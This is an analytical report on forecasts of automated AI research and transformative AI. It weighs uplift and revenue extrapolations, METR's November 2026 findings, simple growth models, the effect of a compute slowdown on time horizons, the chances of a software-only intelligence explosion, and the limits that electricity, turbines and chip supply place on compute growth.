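The simplest version of the uplift forecast assumes that the extra output due to AI, which is uplift minus one, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central estimates were a current uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20x for an Automated Coder. The extra output has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. The Automated Coder would then arrive in the spring of 2028.

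The estimate of current uplift is uncertain. A METR study found only 1.04x to 1.2x, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4x in an internal survey. If today's uplift were 1.2x and the other two estimates stayed the same, the milestone would come about a year later, in spring 2029. Those two estimates are also uncertain, and the doubling time relies partly on Anthropic's surveys. Growing enthusiasm among staff would distort the trend, though overestimating uplift by a constant factor would have little effect on it.

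The revenue method relates the leading AI company's annual revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Revenue has risen tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index. The method extrapolates that relationship to the revenue expected of a company with an Automated Coder. The December 2025 version included a simpler calculation that extrapolated revenue by date alone. At 4.1x growth a year, $20 billion would reach $100 trillion, about the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The newer method can reflect slower data-centre construction, because effective compute determines the index in the model. But revenue is a loose measure of ability, because it also depends on prices and on how much compute companies devote to serving customers.

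Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him almost the same date, but their agreement is weaker support than it seems. Each method sets the effective compute that an Automated Coder needs, and all three then use the same model and compute path to determine when AI reaches it. If that path is too optimistic, all three dates will be too early. The authors also acknowledge that they may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views.

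With Brendan Halstead's settings, the model gives a 70 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90 percent by January 2035. Halstead considers this overconfident and lowers the figures to 60 and 80 percent, partly because AI's weaknesses in reasoning and alignment may become the main obstacle, which would slow the growth of uplift. However, the compute path dates from December 2025, and Halstead has since come to expect more investment, which is a reason for higher figures.

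These probabilities are conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible. They leave out the chance that governments or companies deliberately slow AI down, so an unconditional forecast would be lower. Even under this condition, compute may not be plentiful, because the model's compute path is still an assumption about what companies will be able to build.

### The November revision

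The group changed its forecasts sharply in November, mainly because of METR's investigation of progress at Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR found that the combined benchmark score of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that a change in the growth of training compute did not explain the acceleration, but the public version omits the evidence for this.

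METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the extra speed by October 2026. At 1.9 times the old rate, 80 percent of the 0.9 increase is about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. In August, the forecast chance of so large an effect by November had been less than 4 percent even under Kokotajlo's settings.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Such an AI would be good enough for a company to replace all its human researchers with it. Their simple extrapolations give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will match or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

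If these forecasts are right, a stall after 2030 would come too late to prevent any of this. But the revision depends heavily on the 80 percent figure, which METR treats as very uncertain, and on benchmarks that mostly have clear goals and checkable answers. A Superhuman AI Researcher also needs the judgement to choose good experiments, and models were weak at a task of that kind in METR's November tests. The forecasts have moved by years within a few months, in both directions, so there is reason to use a wider range than any single update gives. That range would still leave a substantial probability before 2030.

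### Kwa's simpler model

Thomas Kwa of METR wanted to know whether the early dates depended on the complexity of the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters. One of them, which controls how much the horizon trend steepens, can move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. In February 2026, Kwa published an alternative with eight parameters in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. It doesn't use time horizons and has two main equations:

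dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

L is human research labour, C is compute and S is software efficiency. The variable f is the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. E is the effective compute at which f reaches one half, and v sets how quickly f rises. As f increases, people can concentrate on the remaining tasks, so the same staff get more done. With 90 percent of tasks automated, each person's effort counts ten times as much. The exponents α and ζ set how much research gains from more labour and more compute.

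Kwa cautiously assumes that AI never automates every task, that automated work cannot substitute for the remaining tasks, and that capabilities accelerate only through faster growth in inputs. Even so, the median forecast is that AI research will become more than 99 percent automated in the second half of 2032.

Kwa describes this as the result at current rates of compute growth, but in the forecast, growth in both compute and human labour slows after 2029. Compute grows 2.6x a year until 2029, close to the growth in new chip capacity and well below the 5x trend in training compute. Its growth then falls to 2x in 2030 and declines towards 1.25x by 2058. Human labour doubles every year until 2029 and grows 10 percent a year afterwards.

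By a rough calculation, AI would need about 6.3 orders of magnitude more effective compute to go from doing 37.5 percent of tasks at the start of 2026 to doing 99 percent. This assumes the middle of Kwa's range for the starting share and a value of v near the middle of its range. Compute growth directly provides about 2.4 of those orders of magnitude by late 2032, and software has to provide the rest. Compute matters more than this split suggests, because it also helps produce the software gains.

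Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress "hits a wall" or someone deliberately slows it. Progress would hit that wall if growth in compute and human labour slowed around 2030, nobody found a better architecture, and AI companies found nothing new to spend their resources on. Slower compute growth alone would not be enough, and the forecast of 2032 already includes a marked slowdown in both compute and labour.

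Kwa gives compute a single path rather than a range, so the model's sensitivity analysis does not show what a full stall would do. It does show that 99 percent automation can slip past 2036 with compute still growing, if automation rises slowly with effective compute and software improvements also become much harder to find. Either problem alone usually does not delay it that long; with β at 0.9, near the top of its range, the date is still 2034.

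### From an Automated Coder to transformative AI

All these forecasts date events inside AI companies. Transformative AI requires an effect on the whole world, and several steps lie between.

| Milestone | What AI can do | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Do all of an AI company's programming | Choosing and interpreting experiments as well as the best researchers |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Replace all of the company's human researchers | Top expertise in other fields |
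| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Match or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Physical work, and widespread use |
| Transformative AI | Change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did | |

An Automated Coder speeds up research by making experiments quicker to write. The benefit shrinks as coding gets faster, because researchers then spend more of their time waiting for compute. Further progress depends increasingly on better research taste and more experiments. In 38 percent of the simulations in the December 2025 version, improvements in taste alone would make each doubling of AI's contribution to research faster than the last. In the median simulation, each doubling would take 20 percent longer than the one before unless coding or compute also improved. A stall in compute growth could therefore matter more after the Automated Coder than before it, and in some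 simulations progress slows until the company gets more compute.

The authors still expect these steps to be fairly quick. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 60 percent chance that superintelligence, AI far better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks, would follow an Automated Coder within three years. The model's estimate was 43 percent. Lifland raised it partly because AI might speed up chip design and production, which the model leaves out. The authors trust this part of the model less than its dates for the Automated Coder, because there is hardly any evidence to test it on.

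Kwa goes further and calls the outcome by 2035 clearly transformative, with AI research output 300 to 3,000 times higher. But the model covers only AI research, not the wider economy. Laboratories, factories and offices would still have to adopt even highly capable AI, and much of their work is unlike METR's tests. METR cautions that an eight-hour time horizon does not mean AI can automate jobs. Its tasks resemble work for a newcomer with no background knowledge, while most jobs involve other people and goals that software cannot score.

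These delays lower the probability of transformative AI by 2036, but they would have to be severe to bring it below ten percent. Halstead's adjusted forecast gives a 60 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, before any stall after 2030 could begin. The overall probability would fall below ten percent only if an Automated Coder that arrived by then had less than a one in six chance of leading to transformative AI in the next seven years.

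## How much a compute slowdown would delay progress

Slower compute growth should slow the growth of AI time horizons. In the model from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. This result depends on the disputed assumption that AI cannot speed up its own development without more chips.

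### From compute growth to horizon growth

The model has two equations, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time. C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the algorithms, so A × C is effective compute. The function F, which converts effective compute into a time horizon, can have almost any shape. The second equation, a standard one from the economics of research, relates the speed at which algorithms improve to E, the compute a company uses for experiments. The exponent λ sets how much additional experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The equation does not include researchers, whether human or AI.

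The result follows in three steps:

1. The horizon grows when effective compute grows. Its growth rate is γ × (growth of C + growth of A), where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by one percent.
2. Dividing the second equation by A shows that algorithms grow at a rate proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate can hold steady only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so in the long run the growth of A is λ/β times the growth of E.
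3. If training and experiments each take a constant share of a company's research compute, C and E both grow as fast as the total.

Putting these together gives:

growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

Growth rates here are logarithmic, so going from 4x a year to 2x halves the rate, because compute grows as much in two years at 2x as in one year at 4x. If γ is constant, everything in front of the last term is also constant, and the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. The authors infer that γ is constant because the horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which is possible in the model only if γ did not change.

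Their estimate of γ is 0.454, and Ho and Whitfill earlier estimated λ/β at about 0.95 for OpenAI. With those values, compute growing 4x a year makes the horizon grow 3.4x a year, or double every 6.8 months. This is encouragingly close to METR's long-run figure of seven months, though Ho and Whitfill's analysis counted researchers as well as compute.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

Whitfill and colleagues then tested whether γ is constant. They needed models with the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute, so they used two families that come in several sizes, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They estimated Qwen's time horizons from benchmark scores and ran METR's own tasks on Llama, though less carefully than METR usually does.

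The horizon should rise with compute in a straight line on logarithmic axes, with the same slope for every model family and benchmark. A single slope fitted all 30 data points with an R² of 0.906 (1 would be a perfect fit). The points flatten somewhat at the top. One likely reason is that Meta trained its Llama models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on the same text, so the larger ones had too little data for their size. Counting only the compute that a run with the ideal balance of model size and data would have needed to reach the same loss raised R² to 0.949.

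The fit covers a respectable range of training compute, about four orders of magnitude, but it comes from only two model families, and the authors do not consider it decisive. It also tests only the first equation. With λ/β near 0.95, almost half of the horizon's growth comes from better algorithms, and comparing models that share the same algorithms can't show whether experiments drive that half. Historical data can't show this either, because compute, staff and spending all rose together.

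The rule is a reasonable guide to the long-run trend but a poor one to the last two years. With the values above, research compute would have to grow more than 13x a year to produce the recent growth of about 10x a year on METR's revised tasks. OpenAI's computing capacity grew only about 4x a year in the two years to the end of 2025. Something other than total compute made the trend steeper, whether reinforcement learning, AI's help with research or both.

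### Ten more doublings

Ten doublings are roughly the distance from GPT-5's horizon of a little over two hours to tasks that take a person a year. If each takes seven months when compute grows 4x a year, the proportional rule gives these times:

| Growth in compute per year | Time per doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 4x | 7 months | 5.8 years |
| 2.5x | 11 months | 8.8 years |
| 2x | 14 months | 11.7 years |
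| 1.4x (stall) | 29 months | 24 years |

A slowdown to 2x before the first of the ten doublings would delay progress by about six years, and a stall would delay it by eighteen. If five of the doublings have already happened, a stall would stretch the other five from about three years to twelve, a delay of nine years. The effect of a stall after 2030 therefore depends heavily on how far AI has progressed by then.

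The table also understates progress in the first years of a stall, because it has algorithmic progress slowing as soon as compute growth does. In the paper's second equation, algorithmic progress falls gradually to its new rate. Half of that adjustment takes only months while compute is growing fast, so the paper reasonably ignores the delay. When compute grows 1.4x a year, half the adjustment takes about two years, if doubling the compute for experiments doubles the flow of new ideas. Including this lag raises the horizon's growth over the first six years of a stall from less than sixfold to about tenfold.

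### OpenAI's projection, then and now

To get dates, Whitfill and colleagues forecast compute using OpenAI's own projection of its spending to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025 (*OpenAI's $350 Billion Computing Cost Problem*). They assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate and that growth after 2030 would match that of 2029–2030. In this forecast, OpenAI's compute stays close to its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

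AI then reaches a 50 percent success rate on one-month tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 under the plain trend. For an 80 percent success rate on the same tasks, the delay is seven years, because the 80 percent horizon is always shorter than the 50 percent one and more of its doublings therefore fall in the slow period. For one-week tasks at 50 percent, the delay is only about two years.

These delays would be longer if the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real. A curve fits those data slightly better than a straight line (R² of 0.972). It implies that each doubling takes more compute than the one before, so the slowdown would delay one-week tasks by seven years instead of two.

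OpenAI has since raised its spending plans considerably. In February 2026 it told investors it was aiming for about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. A July presentation put the figure at about $856 billion for 2026 to 2030 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*), though part of the increase may come from a broader definition, since the July total also covers infrastructure. OpenAI expects to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, which its president, Greg Brockman, confirmed in court (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says*). That amount looks consistent with the higher plans.

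Even so, the plans contain a slowdown. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* gives OpenAI's projected training costs from early 2026: $32 billion in 2026, around $65 billion in 2027 and nearly $440 billion in total through 2030. If that total starts in 2026, about $343 billion is left for 2028 through 2030, so spending would grow by only about 30 percent a year after 2027. With chips improving 1.4x a year, training and experimental compute would grow about 1.8x a year, a little slower than the 2x row in the table. The July plan may imply a milder slowdown.

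The level of compute at which growth slows has clearly changed. Compute growing at 1.8x a year doubles in a little over a year, so a company that enters the slowdown with twice as much compute as planned reaches every later milestone about a year sooner.

The time horizon is also ahead of the forecast. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in the spring of 2026, and one-month tasks are about three and a half doublings beyond that. Even at the old pace of one doubling every seven months, AI would reach them in the spring of 2028, around the time OpenAI's projected slowdown begins. The 2033 date is therefore probably too late for METR's tasks, but it may still be about right for real work. Naam found a roughly 40-fold gap between the two, so real work would require more than five additional doublings, most of them during the slowdown.

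### Whether experiments or researchers limit progress

The strict proportionality comes from leaving researchers out of the second equation. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues put them back, replacing E with a mix of experimental compute and human labour, L:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × (E^(1−α) × L^α)^λ

In one model of OpenAI's progress, α is about 0.67, so labour has twice the weight of experiments. Halving the growth of compute still cuts the horizon's growth by about 45 percent, close to the original estimate of 50 percent. The cut remains large because compute also contributes directly through training, and because OpenAI's staff grew only 1.6x a year, so labour contributed little growth regardless of its weight.

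That staff figure may be too low. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects newer estimates that put staff growth at leading AI companies at 2x to 3x a year. If staff grew at those rates and compute growth fell from 4x to 2x, the cut would be 36 to 40 percent. In a stall, ten doublings would take about 17 years if staff kept growing 1.6x a year, compared with 24 in the table. But a company whose compute budget has stopped growing is unlikely to keep hiring at that pace, so 24 years is probably closer with human researchers alone.

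AI agents that do research could change this completely. In the same equation, the research workforce would have to grow about 14x a year to fully offset a stall. No company could hire that fast, but it could run more and better agents. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That share can't keep growing this fast for long, and in a stall, running more agents would leave fewer chips for experiments.

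It is also unclear whether more research labour can replace experiments at all. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is high, a company short of compute can make up for it with labour, but if σ is near zero, it needs the two in fixed proportions, and extra researchers would add little without more chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for AI research and got opposite answers from two models. In their baseline, compute and labour are strong substitutes. In the alternative, where useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, σ is about zero. It is not yet possible to tell from the data which model is right. The answer depends on whether small experiments reveal what will work at full scale.

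Tom Davidson, who built the takeoff model, thinks compute will probably not be the limit until late in the process, and sets out the case in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The usual economic formula for two inputs that only partly replace each other is:

speed of progress = [½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is compute and L is research labour, both set to 1 today, and ρ measures how easily one can substitute for the other. When ρ is negative and compute is fixed, progress has a maximum speed however much labour there is. A common estimate of ρ from American manufacturing is −0.4. With that value and today's compute, even unlimited numbers of perfect researchers would make progress only six times faster. At −0.2 the maximum is 32 times, and at zero there is no maximum.

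Davidson considers a maximum below ten implausible, because brilliant researchers could design better experiments, stop bad ones early and make every part of the software more efficient. The manufacturing estimates also measure the effect of adding workers rather than having smarter ones, and they come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas AI could multiply research labour by many thousands. Davidson's best guess for ρ is between −0.2 and 0.

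Better algorithms also let a company run more experiments. If it needs half as much compute to train a model of a given ability, it can run twice as many experiments at that level. Davidson considers the objection that only experiments close to the size of the largest runs count. He argues that algorithms kept improving over the past decade even though the world could run fewer and fewer experiments of that size, because the largest runs grew faster than the supply of chips.

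That answers the sceptic's narrowest claim well, but it doesn't fully support Davidson's argument. Total compute for experiments rose enormously over the same decade, so the record doesn't include a period when algorithms improved quickly while compute stayed fixed. Some of the progress may also depend on scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Gundlach and others that pre-training algorithms improved 2.5x a year at the largest scale and only 1.5x at small scale. If so, some of the gains forecasters credit to algorithms would shrink when training runs stop growing.

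### Acceleration without more hardware

Whitfill and colleagues' forecast leaves out researchers, so it also excludes a software-only acceleration, in which AI takes over research and finds better algorithms that let the same chips run more and better AI researchers. They say their forecast holds only until such a feedback loop begins.

Whether the loop would speed up or fade depends on r, the number of times AI software doubles in capability when the total research effort ever spent on it doubles. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) covers the case where AI does all the research and hardware stays fixed. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long as the one before. If r is 0.7, each takes 35 percent longer, and progress fades. If r is 1.4, each takes 18 percent less time, and progress accelerates until r falls.

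Their main evidence is from image recognition, where the central estimate of r is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. After allowing for gains that such estimates miss, they guess that r is between 1 and 4. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three fields of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else held research back, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half.

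If compute stalled, however, r would probably be lower than these estimates, perhaps below 1. The estimates compare improvements in software with growth in the number of researchers, but those researchers also had more compute every year, which caused some of the improvement. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed. They note that, on the limited data available, a software-only acceleration is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

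When r is below 1, progress slows over time but can still be fast at first. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. AI software then improves about 30-fold in the first year, roughly matching the previous annual gains from software and hardware combined. In a more extreme example, r is 0.9 and the first doubling takes three days. The first year then brings about 5 years' worth of progress at today's rate, the second 1.5, and the third about 1. On these assumptions, a stall in compute growth would not push progress below today's rate in the first three years after full automation.

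Davidson gives a 10 to 40 percent chance of a software-only acceleration, defined as effective compute rising by at least five orders of magnitude within a year on existing hardware. Smaller accelerations are more likely. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulations with constant compute suggest that AI progress could easily be more than three times as fast over a year, and possibly more than ten times. But the simulations start when AI can already do all the research, so they cannot show whether AI will reach that point before compute growth stalls.

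Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close AI is to sustaining its own progress by multiplying three quantities: the return to research effort, the effect of more capable AI on that effort, and the effect of better algorithms on AI's capability. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates even when staff and compute stay fixed. They set the return to research at 1, because algorithms and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They use Epoch AI's data to estimate the effect of algorithms on capability at about 6.5. For the product to reach 1, a one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research about 15 percent more productive, since 1/6.5 is about 0.15.

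Their rough figure since the launch of coding agents is 9 percent, and they find that it has been rising. They stress how uncertain it is, and it relies partly on engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them. Chan and colleagues reach a similar judgement, and report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. AI could easily pass a threshold by 2030 that it had not reached by September.

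Crossing this threshold would not guarantee lasting acceleration. AI may improve some parts of the process much faster than others, and the slower parts would then limit overall progress. Some improvements are also limited in size. For example, code that uses half of a chip's capacity can at most become twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts for these reasons. They also distinguish the narrow skill of improving algorithms from the broad abilities that matter to the economy. AI could rapidly get better at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the results, while its progress in medicine or management slowed.

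### What can still improve under a freeze

Even if training runs stopped growing, a company could still buy more chips for experiments. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, if experimental compute kept growing 4x a year, algorithms would keep improving and the time horizon would grow at almost half its old rate. Something like this happened after GPT-4, when training runs grew slowly but the time horizon and spending on research compute both kept rising.

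A freeze on all compute would be harsher, but algorithms would still improve. The table shows how much they would improve over six years if compute and human staff stayed fixed and progress started at threefold a year. It uses Cunningham and colleagues' calibration and assumes that doubling research effort doubles the rate of new ideas. The last column applies Whitfill and colleagues' γ of 0.454.

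| Gain in research productivity per point on the capabilities index | Better algorithms after six years | Longer time horizon after six years |
|---|---|---|
| None (AI does not help with research) | about 8x | about 2.5x |
| 9 percent (recent estimate) | about 24x | about 4x |
| Just over 15 percent (threshold) | about 730x | about 20x |

If compute stays fixed for six years, the time horizon doubles little more than once without help from AI, and twice with the amount of help recently estimated. At the threshold, AI helps enough to keep algorithms improving threefold every year without new chips, and the horizon doubles more than four times.

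A company can also use its existing compute differently. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs. Tripling that share would make the final training run three times larger and the model's horizon about 1.6 times longer, but the company could do this only once, and it would have less compute left for finding better algorithms. Chan and colleagues point out that a company could use less compute by improving the same model through post-training instead of starting a new run each time, but they don't know how far that could go.

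## Electricity and chip manufacturing as limits on growth

A company can add compute only as fast as suppliers can provide chips and electricity, however much it wants to spend. Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined whether physical limits would let training compute keep growing 4x a year. It concluded that a training run of 2×10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute, would probably be feasible by 2030. Epoch was estimating technical feasibility, not whether anyone would pay for such a run.

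### Epoch's forecast and how it has held up

| Limit | Supply by 2030 | Largest run it would allow (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 GW | 10^28 to 3×10^29 |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2×10^28 to 2×10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents for one run | 10^29 to 5×10^30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6×10^28 to 2×10^32 |
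| Latency | Not a supply, but a minimum time per training step | 3×10^30 to 10^32 |

To estimate the power needed, Epoch started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Meta trained it on 16,000 H100 chips, each needing about 1,700 watts including cooling and other equipment, or 27 megawatts in total. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch expected chips to become four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama, or 6 gigawatts.

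Epoch then estimated how much power one company could use for a single training run. US data centres had about 40 GW of capacity, which would reach 90 GW by 2030 if it grew 15 percent a year. Other uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. A company with a third of that could use 8 GW for one run if it committed 80 percent of its share.

Epoch assumed that chip production would grow 30 to 100 percent a year, that one company would hold 10 to 40 percent of the world's stock, and that most of that share would be available for training. The middle of the resulting range was 100 million H100-equivalents, enough for a training run of 9×10^29 FLOP, so power looked like the tighter limit.

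Data and latency were looser limits for 2030 than electricity and chip manufacturing. Latency, the time signals take to pass through the hardware, limits how many training steps fit in a run of fixed length, because the steps have to happen in order. Developers can process more data in each step, but with diminishing returns beyond a certain point. If training compute reached 2×10^29 FLOP in 2030 and kept growing 4x a year, it would reach the lower end of Epoch's range for the latency limit in 2032 and the upper end by 2035. Better networks could raise that limit, but growth at 4x a year would require them soon after 2030.

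So far, compute has grown faster than the forecast required. Growth of 4x a year to 2×10^29 FLOP in 2030 implies about 2×10^26 in 2025, and Grok 4 used about 5×10^26. Epoch calculated that chipmakers would have to supply close to 100 million H100-equivalents by 2030 for one company to get the nearly 20 million it needed. Cumulative sales had reached about 20 million by the end of 2025. If new capacity keeps growing 2.5x a year, cumulative sales will pass 100 million during 2027.

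Data centre construction also looks likely to beat the forecast. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) puts US capacity at about 95 GW by the end of 2027, slightly above what Epoch expected for 2030. The estimate appears to allow for delays, since Goldman counts only about 60 percent of the capacity scheduled for the next year and 50 percent of the capacity scheduled for the next two. But developers would still have to add 36 GW in 2027 to reach it, more than four times what they added in 2025. Horton's *AI is going to run out of power* (2026) cites Bloomberg's finding that only a third of the 12 GW of large campuses planned for 2026 was under construction.

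Epoch was too optimistic about how quickly companies could add power beyond what was already planned. It assumed that a gas plant takes less than two years to build and that transformers, which convert electricity between voltages, take up to two years to arrive. The International Energy Agency's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) reports waits of around five years for gas turbines and two to three years for transformers. Epoch's forecast for 2030 may well come true, but the longer waits make it harder to keep up the pace of growth afterwards.

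### How much power training needs

The power that the largest training run needs grows as follows:

growth in power = growth in training compute / (growth in chip efficiency × growth in run length)

According to *Scaling Intelligence*, a white paper by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), training compute had grown 4x to 5x a year, but the power needed had grown only about 2.2x a year. Power grew more slowly because the efficiency of leading AI chips had improved 1.4x a year and the length of training runs had grown 1.26x to 1.5x a year. The largest runs needed more than 100 megawatts.

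Epoch and EPRI expect the length of training runs to grow only 10 to 20 percent a year from now on, because a company that trains for too long misses out on better algorithms. Continuing the compute trend would therefore take more power. They project that the power needed for the largest run would grow 2.2x to 2.9x a year, reaching 4 to 16 GW by 2030. They also allow that developers may accept smaller runs instead of finding more power.

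Training runs are only part of AI's demand for electricity, since companies also run experiments and serve users. Epoch and EPRI consider more than 100 GW of AI capacity worldwide plausible by 2030, with more than 50 GW of it in the United States. The IEA's central projection is lower, with AI-focused data centres using about 465 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2030, more than three times as much as in 2025. That is an average of 53 GW, or about 76 GW of capacity if data centres use 70 percent of their capacity on average, as Goldman assumes for the United States.

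### From 5 GW to 500 GW

US AI data centres had about 5 GW of capacity in 2025, so reaching 50 GW in 2030 means growing tenfold in five years. Horton extends this pace to 2035 and gets 500 GW, which would use more electricity than all American customers buy today.

The comparison holds if the data centres run almost constantly. US power stations produced an average of 477 GW in 2023, from about 1,200 GW of installed capacity. At 70 percent use, 500 GW of data centres would draw 350 GW, nearly three quarters of that average. Either way, the country would have to add about 90 GW of AI capacity a year from 2030 to 2035. During the building boom of 2000 to 2005, it added just over 200 GW of power plants, or about 40 GW a year. If it repeated that boom and devoted all the new power to AI, AI capacity would reach about 250 GW in 2035.

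Yet even 500 GW would not keep compute growing at its recent rate. A tenfold rise in power over five years is 1.58x a year. If chips become 1.4x as efficient each year, the compute that this power can run grows about 2.2x a year, close to the 2x rate in the slowdown described at the start of this report. For the total compute in US data centres to grow 4x a year, their power would have to grow almost 2.9x a year, reaching about 9,500 GW in 2035, which is eight times the combined capacity of all US power stations.

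If AI got no additional power, companies could still replace old chips with more efficient ones. Compute would then grow by up to 1.4x a year, about the same as if spending stopped growing, provided that chips keep improving. The IEA estimates recent efficiency gains at 30 to 40 percent a year and finds that they are gradually slowing.

Few forecasters expect AI to get close to 500 GW. In the IEA's 2025 projections, as reported in PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030*, data centres use up to about 4.4 percent of the world's electricity in 2035. If world demand grows 3.5 percent a year until then, that is nearly 1,800 TWh, or an average of about 200 GW for all data centres, including those not used for AI. In its 2026 report, the IEA keeps its central projection for 2030 but says growth could be faster afterwards, as investment relieves today's shortages.

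### Ways to get more power

Power stations cost little compared with the chips they supply, so money is not the main obstacle to building them. Epoch estimated in 2024 that a gas plant without carbon capture costs about $900 per kilowatt, while the H100 chips that use that kilowatt cost about $17,000. In Goldman Sachs' *Tracking Trillions*, power accounts for less than 5 percent of the baseline estimate of $7.6 trillion in AI investment from 2026 to 2031. AI companies can therefore outbid most other customers for electricity and equipment, but paying more doesn't immediately increase the supply of turbines or power lines.

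Orders for gas turbines rose 70 percent in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, and a large turbine ordered today may not arrive until 2031 or later. Manufacturers could build more factories, but they remember how the last boom ended. Horton describes how demand for transformers collapsed in the early 2000s, leading the manufacturer ABB to close plants and cut a tenth of its transformer staff in 2005. If manufacturers wait for proof that demand will last, they will expand too late to help much in the early 2030s.

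The IEA reports that new data centres in many places can wait five to ten years for a grid connection. New power plants in the United States also wait about five years, the median time from application to operation. Developers there have applied to connect about 2,600 GW of generation and storage projects, more than twice the existing capacity. Mills (2026) reports these figures from Goldman in *The AI race is hitting an energy wall*.

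The queues to connect to the grid overstate future supply and demand. In Texas, large users had asked to connect more than 230 GW by January 2026, though the state's demand has never exceeded 85 GW. Many of these projects will never be built, because developers apply in several places and build only at the best one. Grid operators in Texas and elsewhere are introducing or considering stricter tests to remove speculative projects, which would shorten the wait for the rest without adding power.

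A data centre with its own power plant can open before the grid can supply it, as Colossus did with portable gas turbines. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas generation for data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. But a site without a grid connection needs spare generators for breakdowns and sudden changes in load, so developers have to install 30 to 70 percent more capacity than the data centre uses. They also compete with other buyers for turbines from the same manufacturers. Small nuclear reactors would avoid the competition for gas turbines, and data centre companies had agreements covering 45 GW of them by the end of 2025. The first are due around 2030, so they could add to supply between then and 2036, but nobody has yet shown how quickly manufacturers can build them.

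Solar panels and batteries are much quicker to make. The white paper *Offgrid AI* proposes using them in private networks to power AI data centres. Horton, who worked on power for data centres in the British government, thinks this could work at 100 megawatts but not at a gigawatt. He says large networks need custom high-voltage transformers, which now take five years or more to arrive. The IEA puts the average wait for transformers at only two to three years, though the largest ones may take longer. Companies could also build many smaller solar sites instead of one large one, if they can divide the computing work between sites.

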